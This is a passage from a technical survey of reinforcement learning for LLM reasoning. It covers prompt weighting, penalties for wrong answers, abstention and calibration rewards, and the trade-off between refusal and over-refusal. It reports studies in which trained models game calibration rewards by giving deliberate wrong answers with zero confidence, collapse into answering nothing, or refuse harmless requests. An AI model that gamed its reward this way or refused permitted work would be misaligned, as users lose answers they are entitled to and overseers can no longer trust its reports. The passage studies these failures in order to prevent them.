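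The ablations suggest that the imbalance tools contributed little. Without distributionally robust optimization, DisCO still beat every baseline at both model sizes. Putting clipping back into this simpler version made entropy collapse and lowered accuracy. Adding the robust objective raised average accuracy in all four combinations of model and score, but at the published settings it should barely have changed the updates. With the log-probability score, τ was 10, so the weights of two wrong answers averaging −0.1 and −0.5 per token differ by only 4%. With the ratio score, every answer's score starts each batch at exactly 1, and the KL limit keeps it close to that. Li and colleagues also found that results hardly depended on τ. Some of the reported benefit may therefore be noise, especially on AIME, where the benefit was largest and each contest has only 30 problems.

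Equal prompt weights can't explain most of the gain either. TRPA, which applies DPO's loss to fresh rollouts, also weights prompts equally and doesn't clip, but it did only about as well as DAPO. Li and colleagues tested the prompt weight separately by removing it from GRPO. The share of training questions that the model always solved then rose faster, and the share it never solved was lower. However, the weight never exceeds 0.5, so removing it also makes the KL penalty relatively weaker, and they report this test only on training questions. DisCO's advantage most likely comes from combining unclipped updates with a firm KL limit.

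### Giving hard prompts more weight than easy ones

DisCO treats a prompt with a 10% solve rate the same as one at 90%. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, favour the harder one. They compared several weights on the difference between correct and wrong answers:

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Advantage of each answer if all are wrong |
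|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Plateau-R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Sqrt-R | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | −1 |
| Linear-R | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1 |

The last column shows that these methods also change the balance between positive and negative signals. When every rollout is wrong, they apply a purely negative update, whereas GRPO applies no update.

The extra weight helped when models started with almost no ability. Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles, starting from about 2.5% accuracy. All the methods reached about 74% after 150 to 200 steps. GRPO then levelled off, while the three asymmetric methods continued to about 80%. Many prompts still had low solve rates at that stage, so the extra weight could still affect training. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3%, and Plateau-R finished slightly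 ahead of GRPO.

Asymmetric weights made no clear difference for models that had already learned to reason. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 38% to between 53% and 56% on MATH with every weighting. Late in that run, almost no prompts had a low but nonzero solve rate. GRPO, Plateau-R and Linear-R also performed alike on the distilled 1.5B model on which DisCO had gained 7.6 points over GRPO, although the problems were different. This result and the arithmetic experiment, in which equal prompt weights did no better than GRPO, support the view that DisCO's gain did not come from its prompt weights.

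Another of their experiments varied the signs while holding the prompt weight fixed. Linear-R has the expected update ∇p/p. Averaging the gradient over correct answers alone has the same expected update, since ∇S = ∇p/p, but it did much worse on the arithmetic puzzles. Because the expected updates match, the difference must come from noise and from prompts with no correct rollouts, which only Linear-R uses.

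Heckel and colleagues also worked out which prompt weight is fastest in a simplified model, where the solve rate grows in proportion to p(1 − p) · ω(p) and the total weight ω on ∇p is fixed. GRPO's weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)), needs the fewest updates. If finding a correct answer takes about 1/p rollouts, the weight that needs the fewest rollouts is Sqrt-R's, 1/(p√(1 − p)). By their formulas, a prompt with a starting solve rate of 10% needs about 11% more updates with Sqrt-R than with GRPO, while one that starts at 3% needs about 25% fewer rollouts. The model assumes unlimited samples, so it can't describe groups with no correct answer.

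*F-GRPO* (2026) borrows from focal loss and multiplies GRPO's advantages by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the prompt's solve rate. With γ = 1, the prompt weights at the three solve rates in the table become 0.27, 0.25 and 0.03. This reduces the weight on easy prompts without giving hard ones more weight than GRPO does. Heckel and colleagues tested the same weighting under another name, and it did worse than their other asymmetric methods.

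DISCO, a method with a confusingly similar name, had mixed results with inverse weights for difficulty and for rare subjects. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4,000 prompts, three-quarters of them from one subject. The difficulty weight gives the same advantages as Linear-R, except that groups with only wrong answers still get zero. Used alone, it raised average accuracy from 26.3% to 27.9% for LLaMA3.2-1B, the weakest of the three models tested, but slightly lowered it for two Qwen2.5 models. This is consistent with extra weight on hard prompts helping mainly when a model starts with low accuracy.

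Weighting each subject by log(1 + 1/share), where share is its fraction of the prompts, gave better results on rare subjects than inverse-frequency weighting on all three models, though the difference was clear on only one. Inverse frequency compensates fully for the imbalance, giving a subject with 8.3% of the prompts nine times the weight of one with 75%. The logarithm compensates only partly, giving it three times the weight.

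### Weighting groups of prompts

A prompt's own solve rate is a noisy guide when it has only a few rollouts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, therefore weight groups of prompts with similar difficulty. Group distributionally robust optimization tries to improve the worst-performing group instead of the average. Their version, Prompt-GDRO, works as follows:

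1. Track how often eight rollouts for a prompt include at least one correct answer.
2. Sort prompts into bins of ten percentage points by this figure.
3. Keep a running average L_b of the training loss in each bin b.
4. Multiply the advantages of prompts in the bin by exp(η · L_b), up to a cap.

Here η sets how strongly the weights favour bins with high loss. The rule approximately minimizes (1/η) · log Σ exp(η · L_b), a smoothed version of the highest bin loss.

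The same researchers tested a second method, Rollout-GDRO, which moves rollouts between bins while keeping the average at four per prompt. It doesn't multiply the advantages by an extra weight. The table shows pass@8 in percent for three Qwen3 base models trained on mathematics.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
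| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods improved on GRPO by similar amounts, so a developer can gain about as much by sampling more where it is useful as by changing the weights. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint. Prompt-GDRO also raised accuracy on GPQA's science questions by 1.6 to 5.3 points, so its benefit extended beyond mathematics. In a separate test on MATH, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%.

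It is less clear that Prompt-GDRO weights prompts by difficulty. Its loss combines the normalized advantages with a KL penalty, and on fresh rollouts the advantages average to zero for every prompt, however hard. Differences between bins must therefore come from the KL term and from changes in the model between updates. The sampling distribution shifted toward bins where 60% to 90% of groups of eight rollouts contained at least one correct answer, which means solve rates of roughly 11% to 25%. The method therefore emphasized moderately hard prompts, not the hardest ones.

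### When every rollout is wrong

None of these prompt weights helps GRPO when a group contains no correct answer, because every advantage is zero. If a prompt's solve rate is p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both correct and wrong answers is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G (*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). At a solve rate of 1%, that chance is only 8% with eight rollouts and 15% with sixteen. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that about 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in a run with sixteen rollouts per prompt, and 35% at the end.

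Such prompts still have some effect if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates on these problems, so the updates mainly kept the model near its starting point.

When a group has no correct answers, Linear-R gives every answer an advantage of −1. When Heckel and colleagues removed these purely negative updates from Plateau-R in the arithmetic experiment, training became less stable and ended with lower accuracy. A smaller step size restored stability but not accuracy, although the result still beat GRPO. On GSM8K, however, groups with no correct answers were so common at first that they dominated the gradient, and Heckel and colleagues ignored them for the first 50 or 100 steps. Purely negative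 updates therefore seem more useful once a model can already solve some prompts.

Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, weights wrong answers by how confident the model was in them. It treats π(y|x)/D as a classifier's predicted probability that an answer is correct, where D measures the prompt's difficulty. The cross-entropy loss then pushes a wrong answer down with weight π/(D − π), which is large for confident mistakes and falls to almost zero for unlikely ones, much as in TOPR.

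For long answers, LENS replaces π with c, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every answer is wrong, D is twice the largest c in the group, and each answer gets a reward of −c/(G(D − c)). For example, if two wrong answers have c = 0.8 and c = 0.6, then D = 1.6 and their rewards are −1/G and −0.6/G. Subtracting the group's mean gives the less confident answer a positive advantage even though it is wrong. LENS therefore moves probability from more confident wrong answers to less confident ones, whereas Linear-R pushes all wrong answers down equally.

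LENS improved accuracy over GRPO in every comparison, across two models and two training sets. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH from 54.1% to 56.6% at pass@1 and from 72.7% to 75.3% at pass@16, averaged over two runs. In a single-run ablation, GRPO reached 56.9% at pass@1. LENS reached 58.1% when applied only to groups with no correct answer, 57.4% when applied only to mixed groups, and 58.6% when applied to both.

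These gains are surprisingly large for such small updates. LENS applies an extra factor of 0.25 to groups with no correct answer, so with sixteen rollouts, the advantages of two answers in such a group can differ by at most 1/64. A single correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of about +3.9. Feng and colleagues also argue that penalizing confident mistakes helps produce a well-calibrated policy, but they report only pass@k, so this claim remains untested.

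Some prompts with no correct answers are probably closer to being solved than others. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) found that models often make no progress on hard prompts for many training steps, then abruptly become able to solve them. Before the jump, the model's uncertainty was concentrated near the start of its wrong answers, which distinguished these prompts from ones that stayed unsolved. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that problems with varied wrong answers improved much more often than problems where the model kept making the same mistake. A solve rate of zero doesn't reflect either difference, so a weight based on solve rate alone is the same for a prompt that is close to being solved and one that is far from it.

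## Penalties for wrong answers and the choice to abstain

On fresh rollouts, the ratio of w+ to w− starts to affect which policy is best once the model can abstain. Abstaining earns the same reward whether or not the model's guess would have been correct, so the penalty for errors determines which questions are worth attempting. Classical theory describes the best policy exactly but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and in one recent experiment training produced a model that answered almost nothing.

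### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and p its solve rate when it does. The expected reward is

a · (p − λ(1 − p)) = a · m, where m = (1 + λ)p − λ

If m is positive the model should always answer, and if m is negative it should always abstain. Solving m > 0 for p gives

p > λ / (1 + λ)

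This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a classifier should reject a case. It is Elkan's threshold with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer and 1 for a missed correct one.

| Penalty λ | Answer if p is above | Expected reward for answering at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.00 |

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model optimized for them should always guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error,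 which is Chow's rule solved for the penalty λ.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested stated penalties on four frontier models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 with a stated penalty of 1. The researchers used these scores only for evaluation, not as training rewards.

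### Training with a penalty of 1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The comparison model also received −1 for abstaining, so a wrong guess was penalized no more than an abstention. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks, with abstention figures calculated by subtracting correct and wrong answers from the total.

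| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two rewards | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three rewards | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The third reward cut errors by more than half but lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points compared with two-reward training. It also did better than supervised training on "I don't know" labels for questions the model had failed 256 times. After that supervised training, Llama answered 19.9% of questions correctly and 33.5% incorrectly from memory.

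The trained models still did not follow Chow's rule closely. Under this rule, a model with λ = 1 should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the models gave more wrong answers than correct ones in every setting. Llama answered 24% of those questions from memory and got a third of its answers right.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the value of abstaining depend on the question's difficulty. For each question, it computes p̂, the fraction of attempted answers that are correct, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. Suppose that of eight rollouts, one is correct, three are wrong and four abstain. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.89, each wrong answer −1.13 and each abstention +0.38. Since p̂ is 0.25, TIAR adds 0.5 to each abstention's advantage, raising it to +0.88. If every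 attempted answer is correct, TIAR lowers each abstention's advantage by 1.

Pan and colleagues add this term after normalization because including it in the reward raises the group mean on hard questions, which shrinks the advantage of the rare correct answers. In their test, including it in the reward lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%.

TIAR doesn't change when abstaining earns more than attempting an answer. An attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, so a reward of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining is larger exactly when p̂ is below 0.5, the same threshold as with a reward of 0. The adaptive term only widens the gap between the two choices. The measured benefit was correspondingly small. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets for abstention F1, which combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often its abstentions are justified. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, against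 72.7% for the fixed reward. Each method was trained only once, so chance could produce that result. Both measures collapsed when the term was added at 0.3 of its strength, although training worked at full strength and without the term, which suggests that single runs vary a good deal.

### How a model can learn to answer nothing

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that penalizing errors can silence a model even on questions it would nearly always get right. In their analysis the model first decides whether to answer, with probability a = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), where v is a logit. The expected reward a · m changes with v at the rate

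a(1 − a) · m

For a choice between two actions, the KL penalty's pull toward the original logit v₀ works out to a(1 − a) · β(v₀ − v), so the total push on v is

a(1 − a) · (m + β(v₀ − v))

If every question had its own logit, the push would stop at v = v₀ + m/β, and with a small β the model would correctly answer when m is positive and abstain when it is negative. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, which can cause problems. In one of Che and colleagues' simulated examples, with λ = 4.5, the model gets 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, so the average reward for answering is 0.45 on easy questions and −3.4 on hard ones. Suppose the two kinds are equally common.

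1. The model starts by answering 88% of all questions and loses about 1.3 points per question.
2. Losses on hard questions outweigh gains on easy ones, so training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions.
3. As a falls, the factor a(1 − a) falls with it, from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to 0.001 at a = 0.001. Easy questions still favour answering, but their push is now a thousandth of 0.45.
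4. The KL penalty's pull shrinks by the same factor, so it can't bring the answers back.
5. The average reward rises toward zero, because a model that says nothing loses nothing. After n steps the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, and the training curve looks like steady improvement.

The KL penalty is also too small to prevent this. Moving from answering 88% of questions to answering none raises the divergence by log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, that subtracts only 0.02 points of reward, against a gain of 1.3. Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref‖π) would make the penalty for abstaining on every question infinite, but developers rarely use that form.

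Collapse in this model requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points, which means that the average solve rate is below λ/(1 + λ).
- All questions share one decision mechanism with a limited range, so the model can't quickly learn to treat easy and hard questions differently.
- Abstaining is an action that the model takes during training.

The mechanism can eventually leave the collapsed state by learning to separate the two kinds of question, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation required.

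### Group normalization erases the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a separate problem. Suppose answers have become so rare that a group of G rollouts contains at most one, with reward r, while the other G − 1 abstain. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r| · √(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the answer is

(r − r/G) / (|r| · √(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

With eight rollouts, this is +2.65 for a correct answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 9. The average push toward answering is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the threshold becomes 0.5, as if λ were 1. A developer who sets λ = 4.5 to get a threshold of 0.82 then trains the model to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time.

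When answers are more common, many groups contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and λ matters again. For questions with solve rates between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects push in opposite directions and the answer rate settles near 1/G, so the number of rollouts (G), which is chosen to limit compute, determines how often the model answers. By the same arithmetic, normalization should halt a collapse when the average solve rate is above 0.5, but only by removing the penalty's effect.

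Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, restores the effect of λ but doesn't prevent the collapse. Replacing uniform groups, as DAPO does, doesn't prevent it either. Che and colleagues proved that replacing these groups leaves the expected change per rollout the same and only concentrates it in fewer training steps.

### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, mixing ones the model usually gets right with ones it usually gets wrong so that answering everything lost points. The model had to start each response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse". They did not normalize advantages, so that any collapse would have to come from the penalty.

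On 500 new questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. After 8,000 steps, it was below 0.00002. The model retained the knowledge, since it got 94% to 97% of these questions right throughout when forced to answer. In a control run, Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the main run, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was almost zero, while the control's reward gradient had a norm of 108.

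A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version began differently, because that model already abstained on about half of the questions it could answer. Its answer rate also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median recovered to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. The late recovery fits the theory, but few developers would keep training for 6,000 steps while the model answered almost no questions.

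These experiments give stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how common it is. Che and colleagues built the question mix to satisfy their first condition, and they haven't tested the free-text refusals that models normally give, which are more complex than the two-token choice.

TruthRL and TIAR did not collapse, and Che and colleagues offer two reasons. Both methods use λ = 1, so there is no larger penalty for normalization to erase. Their training data, often with retrieved documents, may also have been easy enough that answering every question gained points overall. The second reason fits TruthRL's results with documents better than its results without them. On CRAG, one of the four benchmarks, Llama trained to answer everything from memory got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, which loses points at λ = 1. Yet the three-reward model answered more than half of those questions. If its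 training questions were similar, something else prevented the collapse. Perhaps a model that writes out some reasoning before declining can tell which questions to decline more easily than one that must decide in its first token. Short training is a less likely explanation, at least for TIAR, which trained for 20 steps while the collapse took ten.

### Training a stated confidence

Che and colleagues' repair takes abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Only after training does the developer apply Chow's rule, showing an answer if c is above λ/(1 + λ). The reward is

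α · y + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on correctness. The part after α · y is the Brier score turned into a reward. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the reported confidence equals the true probability. Its expected value changes with c at the rate 2(p − c), which is zero only at c = p. Nothing like a(1 − a) multiplies this rate, so the signal persists even at extreme reports.

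The correctness term is essential because a model rewarded for calibration alone could gain by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose and reporting no confidence. If the model honestly reports its solve rate p, the Brier part averages 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.79 at p = 0.3 but 1 at p = 0. Adding α · p with α greater than 1 ensures that a higher solve rate always increases the average reward.

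In simulations with λ = 4.5 and a fairly informative internal signal, the best possible policy answers 46.9% of questions. The confidence method answered 44.2% and earned 97% of that policy's score, while direct training answered none. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with α = 2, coverage (the share of questions answered) rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, while the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. Che and colleagues used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

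Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had earlier trained models to state their confidence in the answer itself. Their method, RLCR, pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is Che and colleagues' reward with α = 1, less a constant. This is the same as grading a model under every penalty at once. Suppose a model counts as answering at threshold t whenever c exceeds t, and then earns 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong. Adding up over all thresholds gives

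- correct: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2
- wrong: −∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²/2

and doubling both gives RLCR's rewards. A model trained on them is preparing for every value of λ, and the developer can choose one later.

### Rewards that invite wrong answers

Some calibration rewards can teach a model to give wrong answers. In a toy task where the model had to predict one of several outcomes, Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier term with a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. The model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0.00. With the Brier term, it reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02.

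Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same failure on real datasets. A reward is safe if an honest report always earns more as p rises. The table compares what an honest report earns with the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training. For the HotpotQA questions, some of the source documents were removed.

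| Reward | Value of an honest report | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | p² | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | p(2p − 1) | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | negative below p ≈ 0.65 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

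Doubling the Brier term makes the expected reward for an honest attempt negative whenever the probability p of answering correctly is below 0.5, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns 0. The model lost a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it gave up where it was least likely to succeed. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Abstaining could again earn more reward than attempting an answer, even though the reward had no separate category for it. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, a third dataset, so testing on a single dataset can miss an unsafe reward.

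Che and colleagues require α to be greater than 1, while Tan and colleagues prove that RLCR's α = 1 is safe. Both are right, because with α = 1 the value is p², which always rises with the solve rate p but is nearly flat near zero. Raising the solve rate on a very hard question from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to the value with α = 1 and 0.11 with α = 2. A larger α matters most for questions that the model almost never gets right.

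The scoring rule also affects whether the remaining miscalibration is overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues built some rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction that was punished less. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models.

### Thresholds set by the user

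A confidence report lets users choose their own threshold afterwards. The alternative is to put the threshold in the prompt and train one model to apply it, as Kalai and colleagues' proposal would require. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed because the model abstained equally often at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to group normalization. The problem extends beyond the single-answer groups that Che and colleagues had considered. In any group with only two distinct rewards, normalized advantages depend on how many rollouts got each reward, not on the reward values. Most groups in the failed method had one or two distinct rewards, so the threshold barely affected the updates.

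The RLEC method leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Without that division, the penalty t/(1 − t), which reaches 9 at t = 0.9, lets a few prompts dominate the gradient. RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b, which doesn't change the best decision, and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. The model learns the differences between thresholds early, under large penalties, and trains more stably later.

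With Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy among answered questions rose from 68% to 81%, short of the 90% requested. The next table compares RLEC with ordinary training on correctness and with RLCR, for which He and colleagues used each threshold as a cutoff on the model's stated confidence. "Shortfall" is the average amount by which accuracy missed the threshold, and "score" is the average reward, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one at threshold t. Both measures cover ten thresholds and pool the questions from eight benchmarks.

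| Model | Training | Accuracy if forced to answer | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B | Correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLCR's shortfall of 0.090 for the smaller model is probably an artefact. A model would get exactly this figure if it met nine thresholds and answered nothing at 0.9, and the missing answers were recorded as zero accuracy. The same figure appears on four of the eight benchmarks. Scoring missing answers this way would make an overcautious model look overconfident, so RLCR's higher score is the better guide there.

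RLEC trains abstention as an action but didn't collapse, possibly because its thresholds are random. At the start of training the average penalty was about 1.4, so answering everything would break even at a solve rate of 58%. By the end, the scaled rewards had lowered the break-even rate to about 41%. The threshold in the prompt also lets the model easily distinguish situations that call for different behaviour.

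In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches on Qwen3-14B. They trained four reinforcement learning variants to follow thresholds in the prompt. They also trained a separate selector to predict whether each of the original model's answers was correct. A filter that needed less compute used the original model's estimate that its answer was true, recalibrated on 500 held-out questions. The table averages results across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Natural Questions (NQ) is a second dataset that none of the methods were trained on.

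| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong among answered | NQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Model's own estimate, uncorrected | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| Model's own estimate, recalibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
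| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector answered 50% more questions than the recalibrated filter and made fewer errors. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably (ROC-AUC of 0.852 against 0.779) and had a better Brier score (0.154 against 0.189). Training each selector took about a third as long as a reinforcement learning run.

The best reinforcement learning variant hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2 points, no more than in a control whose reward ignored the threshold. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest why. Terven and colleagues used a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, which is RLEC's reward with b fixed at 1. When He and colleagues fixed b at 1, their model couldn't distinguish thresholds either. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9 with b = 1 but 9 with b = 0,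 so b = 1 gives a much weaker signal to abstain. Terven and colleagues' runs were also short, with 504 questions each, so they are weak evidence against direct training in general.

### Whether to estimate first and decide later

The X-ray experiments supported the older advice to apply penalties only after training. For abstention, the evidence supports this approach as safer, but not always better. Training directly with the penalty can make a model stop answering, or normalization can cancel the penalty. Having the model report its confidence avoids both problems. However, RLEC matched RLCR's accuracy and beat its score at the larger size.

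That advantage reflects calibration more than the order of the two steps. When He and colleagues plotted error rate against coverage, RLEC and RLCR performed about equally well, so neither was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLEC's higher score came mainly from two benchmarks of obscure facts, on which RLCR was overconfident. Recalibrating RLCR's confidence reports on held-out questions of that kind might close the gap, but He and colleagues used the reports as they were. RLCR's reports also came only in steps of 0.1, so all thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 gave the same result. RLEC's abstention rate changed fairly smoothly across thresholds 0.01 apart.

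In the classical version of the advice, ordinary training produces the necessary probabilities without extra work. A language model's own estimates were much less useful. They lost points on TriviaQA without correction, and after recalibration they scored only slightly better than always abstaining. Training a selector to predict errors produced a larger gain there, but on NQ every method scored below a model that always abstains. A developer who decides when to abstain after training therefore needs held-out questions like the ones users will ask, and has to recalibrate when users' questions change.

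## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

A model abstains when it is unsure of its answer, but it may refuse a request it knows how to answer because it treats the request as harmful. Refusal training can produce a model that answers harmful requests (harmful compliance) or refuses harmless ones (needless refusal, also known as over-refusal). In most experiments, putting more weight on harmful requests reduces harmful compliance but increases needless refusal. Reducing both has usually required changing something other than the weight.

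### Costs and base rates

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and answering a harmful request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. By Elkan's rule, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. The base rate doesn't affect this threshold, but it affects how much evidence is needed to reach it. Every request starts with a 1% probability of harm, so a feature twice as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones raises the probability to about 2%.

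This example assumes a classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless requests each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The ROC-AUC is 0.983 if the centres of the two curves are 3 units apart and 0.998 if they are 4 units apart. The table shows the results for 100,000 requests, with losses measured in needless refusals.

| ROC-AUC | Refuse if the probability of harm exceeds | Harmful requests answered, of 1,000 | Harmless requests refused, of 99,000 | Total cost |
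|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.983 | 50% | 513 | 120 | 25,800 |
| 0.983 | 2% | 102 | 4,160 | 9,200 |
| 0.983 | 1% | 66 | 6,660 | 10,000 |
| 0.998 | 2% | 34 | 1,480 | 3,200 |

At its best threshold, 82% of the requests the weaker classifier refuses are harmless. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones. The better classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds.

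The mix of training examples also affects how heavily the model weighs missed harmful requests against needless refusals. If a share h of the examples are harmful, 1% of users' requests are harmful, and the model learns without weights, it behaves as if missing one harmful request were as bad as 99 · h/(1 − h) needless refusals. Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples therefore implies a ratio of 99 to 1, and a ratio of 50 to 1 needs about one-third harmful examples. This calculation assumes that each kind of training example resembles the requests of that kind that users send.

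Tests of needless refusal are deliberately difficult. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, along with 200 harmful prompts. For OR-Bench, language models rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look toxic. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of both needless refusal and harmful compliance, cites evidence that models often react to such surface features instead of intent. A model that refuses 10% of the harmless prompts in these tests therefore doesn't necessarily refuse 10% of ordinary requests.

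### Which weight an experiment changes

Suppose a safe response to a harmful request earns w+ and an unsafe one loses w−. As with correct and wrong answers, the ratio of w+ to w− doesn't affect the direction of training on that request when the samples are fresh, but their sum determines how much harmful requests count relative to harmless ones. With w+ = 1, raising w− from 1 to 50 raises the weight on harmful requests from 2 to 51.

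That total can change which policy is best, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model's response. A model that can't distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones has to treat them alike, so the weights determine which error it makes, as in the classical situation. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, which cancels any constant multiplier on them. If harmful and harmless prompts have separate rewards, multiplying the safety reward by 50 has no effect, and the developer has to change the share of harmful prompts instead.

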